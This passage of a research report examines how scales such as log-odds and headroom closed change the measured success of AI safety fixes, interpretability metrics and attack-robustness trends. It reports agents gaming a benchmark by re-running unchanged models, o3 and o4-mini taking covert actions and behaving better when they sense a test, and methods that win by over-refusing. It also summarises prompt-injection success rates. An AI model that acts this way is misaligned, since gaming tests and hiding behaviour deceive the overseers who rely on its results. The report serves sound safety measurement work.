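The same property helps to interpret an experiment on a much larger model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a simulated audit, and the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. If both models improved on all ten audited failures, the solution closed 65/72 = 90% of the gap to the released model (own arithmetic). Anthropic reasonably describes the result as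 nearly matching its production models, but even the released model left 28% of the gap to a perfect score.

Changing the scale is a different matter. Although it cannot reorder methods on a single benchmark, it can do so when researchers combine several. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a baseline of 50% and a reference of 99%. Method X reaches 98% and 60%, and method Y reaches 75% and 72% (own arithmetic from invented scores):

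| Scale | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, geometric mean | 45% | 48% |
| Log-odds, geometric mean | 27% | 22% |

Y is ahead on the failure-rate scale because it improves both benchmarks by similar amounts, but X is ahead in log-odds because going from 50% to 98% multiplies the odds of safe behaviour by 49. An agent that optimises the geometric mean could therefore choose a different training method if the researchers gave it log-odds.

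### Agents and human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety also proposed a total of 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

The 85% averages the best method from each of several agent runs, while the 20% averages the proposals of six researchers. The two best human results that the paper marks, 51% and 68%, are well above the human average. Anthropic says that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is consistent with comparing the 82% from the single run shown in detail with 68% (own arithmetic: 82 / 68 = 1.21). Proposals that failed the capability check scored zero in the study, and any such zeros among the human proposals would lower their average.

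Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods all had a true score of 90% on a benchmark with 200 questions and a baseline of 57.7%, each measured score would have a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, or 5% of the headroom. With independent errors, the best measured score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high, which would add 13 percentage points to the measured share of headroom closed (own arithmetic). The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in quality and the study averages over several benchmarks. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues detected among 1,601 methods, the agents tried to exploit this noise by re-running an unchanged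 model to get a higher score.

The result is better evidence for the division of labour that Chen and colleagues propose, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search through many methods and people refine the promising ones. It does not show how the agents would compare with people given the same number of attempts. The study also notes that researchers at leading AI companies might have more time, resources and incentive to develop stronger ideas.

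### Headroom converted to log-odds

In log-odds a perfect reference is infinitely far away, so the conversion needs a finite target. RAGTruth, one of the hallucination benchmarks, tests whether a model's answers stick to a given source, and the untrained model scored 0.577. A hypothetical method that closed 85% of the headroom would reach

0.577 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.577) = 0.937

The log-odds of a faithful answer would rise from 0.310 to 2.692. With a target of 99%, whose log-odds are 4.595, the gap fraction is

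(2.692 − 0.310) / (4.595 − 0.310) = 2.382 / 4.285 = 0.56

With a target of 99.9%, it falls to 2.382 / 6.596 = 36%. The table repeats the calculation for other percentages from the study, all applied to the RAGTruth baseline (own arithmetic):

| Headroom closed | Score reached | Log-odds gap to 99% closed | Log-odds gap to 99.9% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.2% | 8% | 5% |
| 26% | 68.7% | 11% | 7% |
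| 40% | 74.6% | 18% | 12% |
| 85% | 93.7% | 56% | 36% |
| 96% | 98.3% | 88% | 57% |

Moving the target from perfection to 99% only raises the fraction of the gap closed from 85% to 87% on the failure-rate scale, so almost all of the drop to 56% comes from the change of scale.

Measuring in log-odds makes the fix look less complete but increases its measured lead over a weaker fix. The method that closes 85% of the headroom covers 4.25 times as much of the gap as one that closes 20%. In log-odds, the ratio is 6.6 for any finite target, because the target cancels out. Anyone who uses log-odds to argue that much of the work remains must therefore also accept that the agents' advantage is greater than the headroom figures suggest.

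### Benchmark scores and a simulated audit

Chen and colleagues also checked the trained models with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model invents a scenario and tries to draw out the misbehaviour over several turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues define 1 as a clear refusal, 5 to 7 as meaningful partial help with the harmful request, and 8 to 10 as concrete help that the user could act on.

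For deception and prompt injection, they compared this audit score with headroom closed. They ranked all the methods that had passed the capability check and had a positive geometric mean, picked four from different points of the ranking, and ran 100 three-turn audits on each:

| Method | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
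| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the median method gained 6.2 audit points and the winner gained 6.6. On deception, the difference between the winner and the median method (5.65 ± 0.61 and 5.42 ± 0.64) is within the noise.

Chen and colleagues offer three possible readings, and stress that four methods on each of two failures cannot separate them:

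- The benchmarks may have a ceiling. Once a method does well enough on them, further gains may not correspond to anything the audit measures.
- The trained models may be close to the safest behaviour they can reach, since they are small and each method had only about 30 minutes of training.
- The audit gain may grow with the logarithm of the headroom closed. On this reading nothing flattens, and the curve only looks flat on a linear axis.

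Only the last of these is about scale. It would mean that each doubling of the headroom closed adds the same number of audit points, so going from 40% to 80% would help no more than going from 5% to 10%. Taking the logarithm of the headroom closed compresses the top of the range, whereas log-odds and nines stretch it because they include the logarithm of the failures that remain. Plotting the audit scores against nines gained would therefore make the flattening look more severe.

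Percentiles can also produce a flat stretch because they measure only rank. Dozens of methods near the top of a leaderboard may differ by tiny amounts, and the best method would then close little more headroom than the median one. Chen and colleagues therefore also plot the audit gains against headroom closed.

On deception, the method at the 1st percentile improved slightly on the benchmarks but scored significantly worse than the untrained model in the audit. No change of scale can explain this, so the benchmarks and the audit must be measuring different things, at least for weak methods. On prompt injection, better-ranked methods also did better in the audit, so a difference of scale could explain the shape of the curve. This does not prove that the two tests measure the same thing, since two different abilities can improve together.

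The audit gains also differ greatly in size. The best methods closed 82% of the benchmark headroom on deception and 79% on prompt injection. With a rating of 1 as the reference, they closed 1.8 / 6.5 = 28% of the audit gap on deception and 6.6 / 7.7 = 86% on prompt injection (own arithmetic). These audit fractions assume that all steps on the rating scale are equal, which the rubric does not guarantee. They also depend on averages, which can hide rare failures. An average of 2.1 could come from ratings that are nearly all 2, or from 88% of conversations rated 1 and 12% rated 10.

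### Gains from refusing more

A model can give fewer harmful answers by refusing almost every request. In another experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues had three agent teams each optimise one refusal benchmark, and rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, while the accepted ones closed 28.6% and 43.1%. With the most extreme method, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, although the study required at least 58%.

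The pattern recurred when agents worked on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, with Petri as the test. The best accepted method scored 21.6% and the best rejected one 48.0%. With ten failures, a plain geometric mean would often be zero, so the researchers took the geometric mean over the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. The accepted method improved all ten, and this report calculates its arithmetic mean as 25.5%. This report also calculates that the fall in the average audit rating, from 6.20 to 4.92, closes 24.6% of the gap to a rating of 1. Switching between these averages changes the result by about four points, while allowing more refusals would more than double it.

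Rescaling the refusal score can't show whether a model has become useless for harmless requests, so researchers have to measure that separately, as the study did. Its capability check was less sensitive and could miss a drop of about 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. Instruction-following fell for the best method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but every method still passed the check.

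### Covert actions in o3 and o4-mini

The models in these experiments began with high failure rates. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a fix that brought failures much closer to zero. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for such behaviour, measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They used a method called deliberative alignment, which trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. The tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments.

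Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. With zero as the reference, the gap fractions are

o3: (13 − 0.4) / 13 = 0.969

o4-mini: (8.7 − 0.3) / 8.7 = 0.966

OpenAI also tested for deception in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where the rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The table adds two finite targets, one covert or deceptive response in 1,000 and one in 10,000 (own arithmetic from the published rates):

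| Test | Before | After | Gap to zero, failure rate | Gap to 0.1%, log-odds | Gap to 0.01%, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% | 72% | 49% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% | 76% | 50% |
| Deception in chat | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% | 17% | 12% |

Even in log-odds, the training closed most of the gap to a covert action rate of 0.1%. How much the remaining 0.4% matters depends partly on how many chances a model has to fail. o3 closed slightly more of the gap than o4-mini on the failure-rate scale and slightly less in log-odds, but rounding alone could account for either difference. A rate published as 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, so o4-mini could have closed anywhere from 72% to 80% of the log-odds gap to 0.1%.

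The gain in chat is much smaller because the tests measure different things. OpenAI cautions that the reductions are not directly comparable because it used another methodology there. It also suspects that the models sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave better because of it. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to remove signs of such awareness, and decreased when they inserted such signs. The training made the models more aware of being tested, so the real reduction in covert actions may be smaller than the published rates suggest.

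The effect of such an error depends strongly on the scale. Suppose that o3's true failure rate after training is 1% when it does not suspect a test, and that its rate before training is still 13%. On the failure-rate scale, the fraction of the gap to zero that training closed falls only from 97% to 92%, but the log-odds fraction to a target of 0.1% falls from 72% to 54% (own arithmetic). A researcher who prefers log-odds therefore needs much better evidence about rare behaviour, because an evaluation that misses more than half of the remaining failures changes the result much more on that scale.

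### A target failure rate of 5%

From the start, Zhang and colleagues wanted A3, their automated fine-tuning agent, to bring the failure rate below 5%, with capability losses of no more than 1% and as few unnecessary refusals as possible. A3 takes one example of bad behaviour, generates related prompts, and repeatedly adjusts the mixture of training data.

On established benchmarks, fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B with A3 cut sycophancy from 68.0% to 42.0% and raised political neutrality from 45.7% to 70.4%. Zhang and colleagues set the 5% target for the test prompts that A3 generated, but it can also serve as a reference here (own arithmetic, treating one minus the neutrality score as a failure rate):

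| Benchmark | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Gap to zero, failure rate | Gap to 5%, failure rate | Gap to 5%, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 68.0% | 42.0% | 38% | 41% | 29% |
| Political neutrality | 54.3% | 29.6% | 45% | 50% | 33% |

The fractions fall by 12 and 17 percentage points between the last two columns. They would fall further with a stricter target, because the steep part of the log-odds curve lies between the trained model's score and the target. In both cases, training multiplied the odds of good behaviour by almost three.

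The choice of test prompts matters more here. The fine-tuned model narrowly missed the target, failing 5.3% of the time, on generated sycophancy prompts of kinds that A3 had kept out of training. Its failure rate was eight times as high on the established sycophancy benchmark.

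## Interpretability experiments that score one intervention on several scales

Studies that train failures out of models usually publish each result on one scale, so a reader who wants the fraction of the gap closed on another scale has to convert the scores and often guess missing ones. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, report the same kind of fraction when they test which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Some have scored the same interventions with several metrics, which shows directly how much the choice of scale can change a conclusion.

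### Activation patching

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which processes each word position separately. Activation patching tests whether one of these components matters for a particular answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

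1. The researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. They run the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", where the right answer is "Rome".
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run moves back towards "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

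(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

which is the gap fraction with the corrupted run as baseline and the clean run as reference.

The measured fraction also depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a component that works only if two others, A and B, both have their clean values. Restoring only A or only B in the corrupted run closes none of the gap, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the behaviour. A fraction of zero on any scale therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant.

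Zhang and Nanda compare three metrics on the same patched runs. The first is the probability of the clean prompt's answer. The second is the logit difference. In this field a logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion takes the exponential of each score and divides by a common total, which cancels in a ratio, so

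logit("Paris") − logit("Rome") = ln(P("Paris") / P("Rome"))

This equals the log-odds the model would give "Paris" if it had to choose between the two cities. The third metric is the KL divergence of the model's output from its output in the clean run, taken over all possible next tokens.

### The same patches under three metrics

Most of the comparison uses the language model GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved. Some help produce the right name, and two, called negative name movers, make it less likely. Zhang and Nanda patched each head in turn and counted it as detected if the average effect of patching it was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They also tested a task in which a model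 completes the documentation of a Python function, and one in which it has to give a war an end date later than its start date.

The table counts the detected heads when the corruption replaced words with similar ones (for the Python task, it counts combinations of head and word position):

| Task and corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, second "John" changed to "Mary" | 5 helpful, 2 harmful | 5 helpful, 1 harmful | 5 helpful, 2 harmful |
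| Names, first "John" and "Mary" changed to other names | 3 helpful, 2 harmful | 1 helpful | 3 helpful |
| Python documentation | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Later end date | 5 helpful | 3 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 harmful |

Scoring by probability identifies the fewest heads in every row. In the second row, it misses two of the three heads known to supply the right name and both heads that oppose that name.

The first row is missing the harmful head because a probability can't fall below zero. "Mary" has an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so the most negative effect a patch can have is −0.03. The mean effect is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so a harmful head is detected only if its effect is below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. The undetected head had an effect of −0.022. To be detected, it would have had to reduce the probability of "Mary" to under 0.003.

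The logit difference has no such floor. The model gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.481 on clean prompts. Suppose that it gives "John" the same 0.481 on the corrupted prompt, and that the two names always share a total of 0.511. The logit difference then runs from −2.77 in the corrupted run to 2.77 in the clean run. Two patches of equal size in logits have very different effects on probability (own arithmetic from these assumptions):

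| Patch | Fraction restored, logit difference | Fraction restored, probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the logit difference by 1 | 18% | 10% |
| Lowers the logit difference by 1 | −18% | −4% |

A stronger corruption makes the problem worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original answer had a probability of only 0.0005. They then detected neither harmful head using probability, while the logit difference could still reveal them. But the floor can't fully explain the second row of the first table, because KL divergence has no comparable limit and also missed both harmful heads there.

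The all-or-nothing detection rule also exaggerates the disagreement. The head that was not detected on the probability scale in the first row is 1.7 standard deviations below the mean (own arithmetic: 0.025 / 0.015), so a slightly looser rule would have included it.

### When the metric changes the location of a fact

In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. A well-known hypothesis by Meng and colleagues holds that MLP layers do this at the last token of the subject (the final piece of "The Eiffel Tower", for example). Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at every word position, and compared the total effect at the last subject token with the total at the middle subject tokens:

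| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced by a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the last token matters more than the middle ones by one metric and less by the other. A monotone transformation of a single score could not reverse the order, but the logit difference depends on the probability of "Rome" as well as that of "Paris". Summing effects over layers and prompts after choosing the metric can also change the order.

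This second answer is the main reason Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference. A head that raises the scores of all names equally would make "Mary" more probable without favoring it over "John", so it would not change the logit difference. Their argument assumes that the aim is to find the parts of the model that favor one name over the other. A researcher who wants to know how often the model writes "Mary" might reasonably prefer probability. They regard KL divergence as a reasonable alternative because it tracks the whole output.

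A fourth metric can become very large when the baseline in its denominator is close to zero. For arithmetic problems, Stolfo and colleagues divided the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run, then averaged this with a similar term for the wrong answer. In an invented example, a patch that raises the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.101 gives a first term of 100, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives only 1. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak that this metric gives at certain layers and traced it to the tiny denominator.

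The baseline can affect the score as much as the metric does. In the name task, restoring one group of heads recovered 104% of the gap in logit difference when the corruption swapped a name, but 49% when it added random noise. Noise seems to also disrupt the heads that use this group's output, so restoring the group alone no longer closes the gap. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) likewise reports that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers disable parts of a model.

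### How one autoencoder can score 98% and 10%

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret the features more easily than the raw numbers. To check how much information survives, researchers replace the model's activation with the autoencoder's version and measure the cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. They then compute the loss recovered,

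(loss with activation set to zero − loss with autoencoder) / (loss with activation set to zero − original loss)

This metric is the gap fraction with the zeroed activation as the baseline and the original model as the reference. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits it to Bricken and colleagues.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. But with the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Gao and colleagues consider the compute figure more natural. They argue that setting the activations to zero damages the model so much that even a poor autoencoder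 scores well by comparison.

Both figures can be right. The paper's main text doesn't give the losses behind them, so the following values are invented. Suppose that the original loss is 2 and that setting the activations to zero raises it to 10. Recovering 98.2% of this gap leaves a loss of

10 − 0.982 × 8 = 2.144

Suppose also that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.03. A model with a loss of 2.144 then needs

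(2.144 / 2)^(−1/0.03) = 0.10

of the original compute. The exponent is chosen to give this result, so the example shows only that the two figures are compatible. The same assumptions convert other values (own arithmetic):

| Loss with autoencoder | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.800 | 90% | 0.001% |
| 2.400 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 2.144 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 2.080 | 99% | 27% |
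| 2.008 | 99.9% | 88% |

Each further cut in loss requires much more compute than the last, so the final two percentage points of loss recovered take up most of the compute scale. In the example, a loss of 10 corresponds to almost no compute, so the 10% is also a gap fraction, with the same baseline and reference as the 98.2%. The two figures differ only because one applies a monotone transformation to the loss.

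Changing the baseline, the issue Gao and colleagues raise, has a smaller effect here. If the baseline were a crude model with a loss of 3, the loss recovered would fall from 98.2% to 86%. The share of compute would stay at 10%, because even a loss of 3 corresponds to only about a millionth of the original compute (own arithmetic).

The compute figure is hard to calculate because it requires a curve fitted to models trained with different amounts of compute, and few researchers outside large companies have one for a model like GPT-4. The figure is also sensitive to the curve's shape. With an exponent of −0.05 instead of −0.03, the same loss of 2.144 would correspond to 25% of the compute (own arithmetic). A smaller model with the same average loss can also make different mistakes, so it may have different abilities.

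Gao and colleagues also measured the squared error of the reconstructed activations. When they varied only the size of the autoencoder, squared error and the increase in loss followed a clean power law, so either could predict the other. The relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active features after training. Using many more features than in training made the squared error much worse but affected the loss less. A conversion between two scales that holds in one set of experiments may therefore fail in another.

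### What researchers have adopted since

The logit difference has become a common choice. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to score circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and the connections between them. They disable everything outside the circuit and calculate the fraction of the full model's logit difference that remains, with a fully disabled model as the baseline. They cite Zhang and Nanda's recommendation but note that no metric is perfect and that the metric helps define the task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the spread between clean and corrupted logit differences the canonical measure for circuits like the one in the name task.

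A circuit that omits harmful components can do better than the full model, so its fraction can exceed 1. MIB therefore reports two scores over a range of circuit sizes: the average fraction, which is higher when circuits perform well, and the average distance of the fraction from 1, which is lower when they behave like the full model. If one method's circuits have a fraction of 1.2 at every size and another's have 0.8, the first method has the higher average fraction, but both have a distance of 0.2 (own arithmetic). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used both scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the distance score, because a method that correctly finds strong harmful components will include them in its circuits and so lower the fraction.

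*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) applies the fraction to two behaviours that matter for safety, refusal and sycophancy. It calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Whether a circuit meets that threshold can depend on the scale. Under the assumptions of the name example above, a circuit that restores 85% of the gap in probability restores only 76% in logit difference, so it would fail if the researchers switched metrics (own arithmetic). *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses logit difference for the name task and probability difference for the task with dates. It reports the circuit size needed to reach several targets of 85% or more, which at least shows how much the result depends on the cut-off.

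The metric doesn't always matter. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also ran experiments with KL divergence and reached qualitatively similar conclusions. It left KL out of its main results because computers sometimes round very small probabilities to zero, which makes the divergence infinite. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scores circuits by KL divergence, accuracy and the probability of the right token, and also ranks each one against 100 random circuits of the same size. All 75 circuits beat every random one, so this rank shows they are better than chance but can't distinguish between them.

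*SAEBench* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use the older fraction for autoencoders. Both define loss recovered with zeroed activations as the baseline, the choice Gao and colleagues criticised. *SAEBench* adds that a good trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features is necessary but not sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also allows average activations or random noise as the baseline. These alternatives would usually produce different percentages for the same autoencoder.

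Small gaps are a problem here too. Barez and colleagues warn that fractions become hard to interpret when the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal. They point to a newer metric that always lies between 0 and 1, but don't present any of their survey's own metrics as uniquely correct.

### From computation to behaviour

All these fractions measure how much of a model's computation an explanation or patch preserves, but even a perfect score would not guarantee understanding. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large autoencoder could reconstruct every activation exactly by giving each one its own feature, yet explain nothing. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether, of two circuits of the same size, the one that reproduces the full model's behaviour less well on new prompts can score higher on the usual fraction. Where that happens, no monotone transformation of the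 fraction can help, because the fraction ranks the circuits in the wrong order.

These experiments show that the choice of scale can change which component looks important and whether a result looks nearly complete. They don't measure harm, so they can't settle which scale to use for safety. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, one refusal score measures how far an activation points in a direction associated with refusing. If a circuit restored 85% of that score, we still wouldn't know how many harmful requests the model would refuse, or how much damage would result from the requests it didn't refuse.

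## Failure rates under repeated attempts and wide deployment

The damage a model does depends on both its failure rate and how many chances it gets to fail. An attacker whose hidden instruction doesn't work can write another, and a popular assistant answers millions of requests a day. The people responsible for such a system may care more about the chance that at least one attempt causes a failure than about the share of attempts that do.

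### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the probability of failure in one attempt. If k attempts are independent, the model gets through all of them safely with probability (1 − p)^k, so

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the p^L calculation for chained steps, with safe attempts in place of correct steps. In the worked case, where a fix cuts the failure rate from 40% to 10% and the reference fails 1% of the time, the gap fraction for ten attempts is

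(65.1 − 99.4) / (9.6 − 99.4) = −34.3 / −89.8 = 0.38

The table adds one attempt and a hundred (own arithmetic):

| Attempts | Baseline | After the fix | Reference | Gap fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 1% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 65.1% | 9.6% | 38% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.997% | 63.4% | 0.007% |

After a hundred attempts, the baseline and the fixed model have each almost certainly failed at least once, while the reference has a 37% chance of never having failed.

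For any given k, the formula is a monotone transformation of the failure rate. But here k is a fact about exposure: who can reach the system, how often they can try, and whether anyone stops them. Suppose that one company puts the fixed model in a tool that locks after a single suspicious request, and another puts it in a public chatbot that allows a hundred. The first could truthfully report that the fix closed 77% of the gap, and the second that it closed almost none. How people use a system therefore partly determines which scale applies to it. (If each failure does separate damage, the expected number of failures, kp, may matter more, and its gap fraction is 77% for every k.)

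The number of attempts, k, has little effect on the gap fraction while the chance of at least one failure is small. That chance, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is then close to kp, so k cancels from the fraction. With per-attempt failure rates of 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the gap fraction is 77% for one or ten attempts but 39% for a thousand (own arithmetic).

Even when a model rarely fails on a single request, at least one failure can be likely over many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests in one test without production safeguards such as real-time monitoring. If users sent 1,000 requests from the same mix, the chance of at least one harmful response would be 94.5% (own arithmetic).

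### Prompts that differ in difficulty

Models fail often on some prompts and almost never on most others. If every attempt uses a new prompt drawn at random, the formula still holds, with p as the average failure rate. But if an attacker keeps retrying the same prompt, we have to apply the formula to each prompt separately and then average the results. This average is never higher than the value the formula gives for the average failure rate, and it can be much lower.

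Suppose again that the fixed model fails 1% of the time on nine prompts in ten and 91% of the time on the tenth. Its average failure rate is 10%, as before, and the baseline and the reference fail equally often on every prompt. The gap fractions are now very different (own arithmetic):

| Attempts on the same prompt | 10% failure rate on every prompt | Failures concentrated on one prompt in ten |
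|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 38% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 90% |

The fix matches the reference on nine prompts in ten, however many times each prompt is tried. It makes the model worse on the remaining tenth of prompts, but the baseline would also almost certainly have failed on those within ten attempts.

Published tests show that independence can be a poor assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred (own arithmetic), so the formula's result is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt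 succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 independent attempts, success would be practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

Failures can also be linked across users. An attacker who hides an instruction on a public web page reaches every AI agent that reads the page. If the instruction works on one agent, it will probably work on others that run the same model, so their visits to the page are not independent attempts.

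### Attack compute and log-odds

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how success grows with an attacker's effort. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The models performed six classification tasks:

- detecting spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
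- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- comparing the lengths of two words

A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. Three automated attacks added text to the prompts. One tried random text, and the other two searched for text that would push the model towards a wrong answer. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that a model handled correctly before the attack, so that poor ability would not be mistaken for poor robustness.

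They plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the computation spent on the attack. Let ρ be the success rate and κ the attack compute. A straight line on these axes means

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀ κ + b

for a slope a and a constant b. Raising 10 to the power of each side gives ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b·κ^a, and solving for ρ gives

ρ = 10^b·κ^a / (1 + 10^b·κ^a)

When success is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so ρ ≈ 10^b·κ^a. The success rate then follows a power law with exponent a. When success is nearly certain, the share of attacks that still fail is

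1 − ρ = 1 / (1 + 10^b·κ^a) ≈ 10^(−b)·κ^(−a)

which is a power law with exponent −a. With a slope of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the attack compute doubles a low success rate, and it halves the share of failed attacks when few attacks fail. A plot of the plain success rate would flatten at both ends and hide these regularities.

If the baseline, the fixed model and the reference have parallel lines, the distances between them in log-odds are the same for every attack budget. The gap fraction in log-odds is then also the same, although the fraction in failure rate still changes. The next table compares this with independent attempts, starting from failure rates of 40%, 10% and 1% and assuming a slope of 1 (own arithmetic):

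| Attack effort | Failure rate, independent attempts | Failure rate, parallel lines | Log-odds, parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% | 43% |
| 10 times as much | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| 100 times as much | 0.007% | 14% | 43% |

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p and all prompts are equally difficult, the odds of success within k attempts are (1 − p)^(−k) − 1. These odds grow roughly in proportion to k at first but exponentially later, so they don't form a straight line on log-log axes. Prompts of unequal difficulty can straighten the curve. Let c = −ln(1 − p) for each prompt. If c has an exponential distribution with mean m, so that most prompts are hard to attack and a few are easy, the average chance of surviving k attempts is 1 / (1 + mk). The odds of success are then exactly mk, which is a straight line with a slope of 1. This shows only that unequal prompts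 are one possible explanation for a straight line. Two of the attacks in the experiments improve their text step by step, so their steps are not independent attempts.

In the experiments, attack success rose smoothly with attack compute for both model families and all three attacks, even after adversarial training, in which the models learned from attacked examples. When Howe and colleagues measured attack compute as a fraction of each model's pre-training compute, the log-odds of success usually rose more slowly for larger models, so the log-odds gap between small and large models changed with the attack budget. But under one attack on spam detection, the log-odds rose faster for larger Pythia models, and under another attack, model size hardly mattered for the password and word-length tasks. On the harmlessness task, larger Qwen2.5 models appeared to hold up better as attacks grew stronger,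 but the fitted trend showed the opposite, and Howe and colleagues warn that the fits there "can be deceiving".

The slope also converts a difference in log-odds into the extra compute an attacker needs. On spam detection, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pre-training compute succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% afterwards. The odds of success therefore fell at least ninefold, from 1 to below 1/9. If the training did not change the slope, an attacker would need at least 9 times as much compute to get back to 50% with a slope of 1, and at least 81 times as much with a slope of 0.5 (own arithmetic). This is a good reason to use log-odds when attackers can make more attempts, but only over the range where the line fits.

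Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they compared, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the compute to maintain a 2% success rate. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and might eventually favour defence if the trend continues. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and it may not carry over to models that write open-ended answers.

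### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

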